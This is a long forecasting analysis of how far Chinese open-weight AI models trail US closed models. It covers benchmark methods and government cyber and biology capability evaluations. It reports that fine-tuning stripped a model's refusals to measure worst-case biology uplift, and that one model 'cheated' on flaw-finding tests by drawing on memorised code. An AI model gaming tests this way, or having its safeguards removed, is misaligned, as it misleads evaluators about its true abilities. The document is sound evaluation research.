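CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

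pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)

When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are always the same multiple of the weaker one's. CAISI converts ability into points in such a way that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, had 1,260 points and V4 had 800. That is a lead of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and

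3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving any given task. It would solve 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 solved half, and 58% where V4 solved 10%.

"Triple" is a rounded figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, describes the same kind of scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds. On that basis, 460 points multiply the odds by about 14.

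The factor applies to single tasks, not to average scores. If a test had one task that V4 solves 90% of the time and another that it solves 10% of the time, V4 would average 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 58% of the time and average 79%. The odds calculated from these averages differ by a factor of less than four, so a twelvefold advantage can look fairly modest in a table of results.

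### Where V4 fell short

CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6, the model DeepSeek compared it with, show where the two accounts part ways.

| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly private | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 46% | 32% |
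| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | public | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | public | 72% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | public | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 94% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 92% | 97% |

V4 was ahead on the last four tests and nearly level on GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 16 or 17 points on the two tests whose questions it was least likely to have seen. This fits the contamination explanation, but V4 also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Those puzzles and PortBench require a model to work through many steps with software tools, so V4 may simply be weaker at long tasks.

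The table also shows the effect of saturation. Models get nearly everything right on all three mathematics tests, so their scores would be close even if one model were much better than another. A forecaster who relied on these tests would conclude that V4 had caught up completely.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight and tested abstract reasoning with ARC-AGI-2 alone, so one test on which V4 did badly determined a fifth of the result. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it left out abstract reasoning and found the model level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The drop from eight months to six does not show that China was catching up, because both the model and the tests had changed.

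The formula is also simple. It gives each model a single ability score, even though V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it on abstract puzzles. It also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more flexible, as scaling01 explains, because it estimates a slope as well as a difficulty for each benchmark. CAISI says it chose the simpler formula because that version predicts results well.

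A further difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. CAISI gave every model the same generic tool-use software and token budget. This is fair in one sense, but a developer's own software may suit its model better. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. In its table for Kimi K2 Thinking, R1 scored 25.4% on that test, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported. Prompt wording also affects results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

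The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts on different models. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Someone who cares about cost could let a cheaper model work for longer and get better results from it.

CAISI may have a motive to find an American lead, because its department also runs the export controls on chips, but its procedure offers some protection against bias. It chose the tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose which of its results to publish. It also ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a badly configured host is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag. The figure is best read as the lag on a demanding set of tests that gives heavy weight to unfamiliar problems, which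 is reasonable to measure in a model that might be dangerous.

### One model, several lags

The lag depends more on which tests are used than on which model is tested. The table below compares three Chinese models using their developers' own figures, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a broader or more private set of tests. The index figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* for the first two models and from scaling01 for Kimi K3.

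| Model | Developer's figures | Artificial Analysis index | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | about 2 months | 2.2 months | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.6 to 2 months (coding only) | 3.4 months | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | about a week | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch AI's index) |

The one-week lag for Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's launch results, in which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier, on 19 of 35 tests. Twenty-four of the tests covered vision or the use of software tools, and scaling01 points out that none covered long documents, cyberattacks, biology or serious mathematics.

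By scaling01's count, tool use and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Chinese developers have worked hardest on those skills, which are easy to train because they can be scored automatically. The index has since changed. Its current version combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because of such changes, Raschka used the firm's separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On that scale, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

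Some of the spread is measurement error. From early results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, the lower end matches GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out seven months before K3, and the upper end matches GPT-5.5, which came out less than three months before it. The uncertainty about this one score covers most of the range between optimists and pessimists. New closed models come out at intervals, so a difference of a point or two can change the estimated lag by months.

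### Whether the gap was small or large around R1

The LessWrong study found that the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows nearly the opposite, that the gap peaked at almost ten months at the end of 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months.

This conflict is partly due to timing. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, which came out less than four weeks before R1. V3 was not a reasoning model, and on the difficult tests in today's index it only matched Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. R1 then matched o1-preview, from September 2024, which cut the lag to about 4.3 months. A forecaster would therefore have found a much smaller gap at the end of January 2025 than at the start of the month.

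Whether R1 had caught up is less certain. Cloutier and colleagues chose a separate set of tests for each period, because developers learn to do well on any popular test until it no longer separates their models. On the tests for the reasoning period, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore took 130 days to match o1-preview if the original R1 counts as a match, and about twice as long if it doesn't. R1's results against o1 fit both views, since it was level in mathematics and behind in factual knowledge.

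The studies disagree more seriously about what has happened since. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. They date the present period from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which open models took 4.8 months to match. But GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time and scored higher on their tests, stayed ahead for six months. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time has fallen by less than a third.

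An analysis by Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, helps explain the disagreement. It calculated open models' lag separately for 18 tests from Artificial Analysis and found that the average had stayed just under five months throughout. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it grew moderately. Open models will therefore appear to be catching up on an index weighted towards coding, but falling behind on a set of private reasoning tests. Lambert likewise finds them very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others.

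High scores also do not guarantee that a model is as useful as its rivals. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### A defensible range

For general ability in late 2026, a forecaster can defend a central estimate of about six months for the lag, with a range of three to ten. Raschka measured a lag of roughly three months on 3 December, using a single index. The upper end comes from the private benchmarks in the LessWrong study. Epoch AI's figure is six months when an open-weight model has to score higher outright, and CAISI found the same lag for GLM-5.2.

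Within the range, the lag in reaching a threshold depends on the skill. It is more likely to be three or four months for short coding tasks that a program can score, and eight or more for long, unfamiliar tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag for cyberattack near the middle, at six to seven months.

A forecaster might still put the probability of a lag of a year or more at about 10%. Chinese models have trailed by as much as 14 months since 2023, and the upper end of scaling01's 90% band for reaching the level of Claude Mythos Preview was also 14 months. New chip controls or a new kind of training could bring back such a lag.

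There is even less evidence that open models have caught up with closed ones. Doubleword had predicted from a trend line that they would do so on 3 December 2026, but on that day the best open model was 93 days behind.

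## The assumption that general test scores show dangerous capabilities

Most estimates of the lag come from tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, programming and science questions. A forecaster who uses these estimates to predict when models will have a dangerous capability assumes that general scores also show how well a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

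R1's results give reason to doubt this assumption. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it also listed scores for several other models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. In CVE-Bench, a model must exploit known flaws in web software, and Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
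| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 update) | 89.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) | 85.5 | 42.2 | 49.5 |

GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. R1 was only 2 points behind GPT-5 on general knowledge but 57 points behind on the hacking puzzles. GPT-5 and the three Chinese models come in the same order in every column, so the general score showed which of them was better at hacking, though not by how much. gpt-oss is an exception, since it had the lowest general knowledge score but still beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench.

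### Short tasks and a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI looked for closed models that performed like the best open-weight ones and compared their release dates.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

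AISI then tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

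AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, whereas its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given six to ten. It has less confidence in the network result because it has few such networks and can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to forecasters because planning improves with general training, so a model that stalls for the second reason could become a better attacker without further training in security.

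The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes the simulation could attack a small, poorly protected company, but the result is weak evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

### Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model whose general test scores made it look more dangerous than it was, since they put it only a week to five months behind the frontier. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

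Their main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The score is the share of all milestones reached.

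*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the US models.

For a threshold defined as full control of the target, the institutes' results were 0 for Kimi K3 against 20, and the milestones that Kimi K3 did reach don't count. The average scores of 32% against 76% could suggest instead that it was a bit less than half as good. Forecasters should therefore look at results for the step that defines the threshold, not at the average.

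Even zero successes out of 41 don't prove that a model lacks the ability. If it succeeds at a share *p* of such tasks, the probability that it fails at all 41 is

(1 − p)⁴¹

This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 7%. So Kimi K3 might be able to take full control through one such flaw in fifteen, and there would still be a chance of just over 5% of seeing no successes in the test.

The same model did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

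The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the institutes could run only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines, and its results support the same conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the tasks that required finding serious flaws in real software. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 had most of the basic knowledge but lacked the reliability to complete a long operation.

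### When general scores make a model look too safe

General test scores can also understate dangerous capabilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to a model six months older, but equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A forecaster who applied the six-month general lag to hacking would have expected this level of ability two months too late.

The four-month lag makes GLM-5.2 look more capable than it is, however. In the same assessment, it scored 98.6% on a school mathematics test, against 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, but 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2%. The lag is short despite the ExploitBench gap because closed models improved suddenly in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had reached the level they held just before then, so its lag would be short however large the improvement was.

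Z.ai then worked on this weakness by training its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws, with practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once. GLM-5.2, launched only two months earlier, had solved none of the scenarios.

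In October 2026, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cyber capability. But it never led in general ability. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 led until K3.1 Pro took its place. Someone who followed only the general ranking that autumn would have focused on the Chinese company behind Kimi rather than the one behind GLM-5.3.

### Whether open models repeated the leap of April 2026

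Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview then did so in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). When AISI published its estimate in July that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, the open-weight models it had studied had only reached levels from before this advance. AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether later open-weight models would make the same advance.

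Over the next five months, open-weight models did repeat most of the leap.

- **Kimi K3** completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its weights came out on 27 July, 111 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. With so few runs, the difference between one success and three could be chance, but on ExploitBench Kimi K3 was clearly behind.
- **GLM-5.3** followed on 28 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close to that model, not equal to it.
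- **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, with weights from early November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. This result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restrictions on Chinese companies, so it has a motive to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. But it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a free model has nearly caught up with one of its own. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

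AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which makes the model's result more striking. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Progress at the frontier had sped up, and the ability of models that anyone can download rose about as fast.

### The lag in cyberattack

Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag with a version of its capabilities index that combines only security tests. These tests can also mislead when models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that such scores at first largely hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

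By this index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, but the figure depends on the date from which one counts. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared the best open-weight model at the time with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago" in *The Epoch Brief*. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, around the launch of Mythos Preview, which fits Anthropic's comparison. On that reading, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind when its weights came out in August.

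Lyptus Research instead measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. This means that at any given time, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

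| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | internal tests | releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | several security tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks | several | 5.7 |
| Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 |

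The 2026 estimates agree more closely than the estimates for general ability, although the testers used different tasks and models. A forecaster can reasonably expect an open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability five or six months after the first closed model, with a likely range of four to seven months. The upper end is the better guess for a threshold that requires long, reliable operations against defended targets.

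That central estimate is nearly the same as the six months for general ability, so for cyberattack the assumption works fairly well for open-weight models as a group. It fails for individual models, since Kimi K3 was weaker than its general scores suggested and GLM-5.3 was stronger. This matters for forecasting when a model will first cross a threshold, because that depends on the strongest individual model.

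### Biology

The evidence on biology is older and much thinner. The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI, which wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 would add to the danger from open-weight models already available. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and to stop refusing requests. They compared it with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 update), Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

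| Test | What the model has to do | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | find errors in laboratory protocols | slightly ahead of R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | no clear difference from any of the three |
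| TroubleshootingBench | work out what went wrong in an experiment | clearly ahead of all three |

The American model had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, whose questions PhD scientists wrote from protocols they had used and that are not available online. As in mathematics and programming, the Chinese models trailed the American one most on questions they could not have seen before.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that gpt-oss added little, and it did find this. But it gave only its own model the special training and a web browser, which biased the comparison against that result. The Chinese models could probably do more than they showed, so the finding that they were nearly level with gpt-oss is fairly solid for mid-2025.

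SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points above R1 with a browser. o3 was about six weeks older than this version of R1. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it tested neither.

A gap of a few points can't be converted into months of lag without scores for earlier closed models on the same tests. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "High" threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so scoring close to o3 did not mean that these models were dangerous by OpenAI's standard.

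One result in the study supports using general scores. OpenAI had removed about half of the biology-related material from gpt-oss's training data, but not from the data for its closed model o4-mini. The two models had similar scores on general tests, and after OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they had similar scores in biology too. In this case general ability predicted biological ability better than the training data did, but the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company.

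### What is missing for the models of 2026

None of the 2026 cyber assessments described above estimates a lag for biology. AISI's July study covers only cyberattack, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the results show the model's safeguards rather than its ability. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models and less often than other Chinese models.

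CAISI's science tests are no substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, which includes some biology questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. But Wallace and colleagues found that models could answer written questions very well and still fall far short of experts at finding faults in a protocol, which is closer to what a person in a laboratory needs.

SecureBio got access to OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it could also test a version without biological safeguards. Anyone can run the same sort of test on a Chinese model once its weights are public, so the main obstacles are money, time and access to the private questions. Published scores for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on SecureBio's tests would help forecasters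 more than another general ranking.

Until then, forecasters have to extrapolate. In July 2025, OpenAI began to treat a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If the three-to-ten-month lag in general ability also applies here, open-weight models reached a similar level between October 2025 and May 2026. This estimate may be wrong, because open-weight models could lag much further in laboratory troubleshooting than in general knowledge. OpenAI's classification was also a judgement about risk, so matching ChatGPT Agent's test scores would not show whether a model can help a novice. But the lack of published evidence that open-weight models have crossed the threshold is only weak evidence that they haven't.

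### Why a score on release day is a lower bound

A test on release day measures the published model with the tester's software, instructions and budget. Later users can change all of these, and they can also leave the model as it was. The best result that anyone ever gets from the weights can therefore only be equal or higher:

score on release day ≤ best score anyone later gets from the same weights

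Evaluations often fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. AISI, for example, says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and that its results probably underestimate them slightly.

The budget alone can make a large difference. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the hacking tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reports. At one doubling every 5.7 months, this is worth

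5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress, more than the whole lag between closed and open models. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and an open-weight one might gain less. A bigger budget may also help both sides equally. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. So a larger budget need not shorten the lag, but it does bring forward the date on which a model passes a fixed threshold.

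Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At a success rate of one in ten, which Kimi K3 achieved, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Failed attempts on a real network may alert the defenders, so repetition helps most where an attacker can work in private, for example when searching published code for flaws.

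Further training is the other way to improve a published model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good engineers and a few million dollars for computing, far less than building such a model from scratch would take. They first removed gpt-oss's refusals, which did not harm its general ability. The published gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The specially trained version scored above the experts' level of about 20%.

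The same approach achieved almost nothing for cyberattacks. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and special training improved its results on professional-level puzzles only slightly. It completed none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, either before or after the training. It mostly failed through poor planning, such as wasting time or giving up on a good idea too soon. But OpenAI had only 264 puzzles to train on, and Z.ai has since shown with GLM-5.3 that a company can make a model much better at attacks within a couple of months.

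A model's true ceiling is therefore probably far above its first score if it refused many questions or had few tools in the test, and close to that score if its developer had already trained it hard on similar tasks.

The bound applies to scores on a given test, and some scores exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec, the model drew on code it had memorised in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the correct version of a program can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Closed models do this too. If a threshold concerns finding new flaws, such a result could be too high even on release day, although later users will get more out of the model in other ways.

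An open-weight model can therefore cross a dangerous-capability threshold months after its release, when somebody finds a better way to use or train it. A forecaster who checks for crossings only when a new model comes out will date some of them too late. Testers would have to retest older models to notice these crossings.

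## The assumption that the strongest models will not be released as open weights

US-centred forecasts assumed that developers would keep their best models closed, either to sell access or because they feared misuse. Meta was the main exception. By Raschka's measure, its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024. Many Chinese developers at first built their models on Llama, so anyone worried about open weights in 2024 had good reason to focus on Meta rather than China.

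There was also a political argument for ignoring China. The Chinese government censors what its citizens read, so it seemed unlikely to let companies give away models that users can retrain to say anything. Observers have speculated about a clampdown since R1, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but the releases have continued.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

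Open weights reach foreign users who might never sign up for a Chinese company's own service. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main model, which may bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, but it released Qwen3 under a licence that allows commercial use, which is consistent with wanting businesses to depend on its models. It is uncertain whether this will be profitable, since people can download a model without buying anything.

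Publishing the weights also helps a company that is short of chips and has to divide them between training its next model and answering users' requests, because other companies can then answer those requests on their own hardware. TechNode reports, for example, that Huawei announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on two of its chip systems. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and rely on partners. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted local versions of DeepSeek's models. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, but the motive is consistent with the decision of Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, to keep its large Qwen3-Max closed.

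Baidu fits less well, because it is also a large technology company but moved towards open weights. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet in June 2025 the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing strong models for free, which made it harder to sell access to a closed one. Baidu's reversal is the best evidence that competition at home affects whether companies release their weights.

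The evidence that open release helps with recruitment is weaker. Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers see open release as a way to gain credibility, and Webster adds that the attention helps startups find staff and investors. This is plausible, but it rests on what people in the industry say rather than on hiring figures.

Official support does more to explain why companies were free to publish than why they wanted to. The government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 development plan, and a more recent policy encourages universities to give researchers credit for open-source work. But DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention.

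If competition and scarce chips are the main reasons for publishing weights, they apply most strongly to a company that is behind and has little computing power. A company with the best model and plenty of chips could charge high prices for access, so it would give up much more by publishing the weights.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai already have both closed and open-weight models, according to *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release the weights of their flagship models, though Moonshot and Z.ai now do so some days after launch.

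### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also publish a model after deliberately making it weaker. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. The model is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on.

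In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an unpublished test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It must then gain the ability to run any code, with the software's usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

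| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (also open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

These percentages correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks, although 42 or another multiple is possible. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data removal. If the removal had no effect and the two versions differed on only two tasks by luck, the released version would be the one to fail both a quarter of the time. Moonshot's figures are therefore weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The rise from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for K3.1 Pro is much too large to be luck.

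Even if the reduction is real, an attacker could make up for it with more attempts. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, a score of 81% would mean a 42.5% chance of success per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.425)³ ≈ 0.81

With five attempts, the released model would solve

1 − (1 − 0.425)⁵ ≈ 0.94

or 94% of the tasks, more than the other version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so catching up would take more attempts than this, but someone working in private on a copy of the software can afford them.

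Outsiders can now test the released model, and the UK's AI Security Institute found it about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5. But outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without the test and the version of the model trained on the security data. Moonshot presumably still has that version, which matters for dating when any model, released or not, first crossed the threshold.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro is still weaker in this area than closed models released three or more months earlier. It also says that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has reviewed for security. If Moonshot sticks to this principle, its open-weight models will trail closed models in hacking by at least three months, which gives forecasters a minimum lag for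 one company. But Moonshot decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and DeepSeek has an open model that did slightly better on the same test.

### Beijing's moves in 2026

Webster convincingly explains why censorship has not ended open releases. The Chinese government controls the internet through identity checks and surveillance, and it regulates AI services within the country. Developers also train some political limits into the weights. A dissident could in theory modify a model and run it privately, but running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The dissident would still have to use monitored platforms to share the results widely.

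Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a clampdown. In May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a three-level system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to use in China. In June and early July, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Potkin's sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. A day after Potkin's report, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted policy analysts who thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

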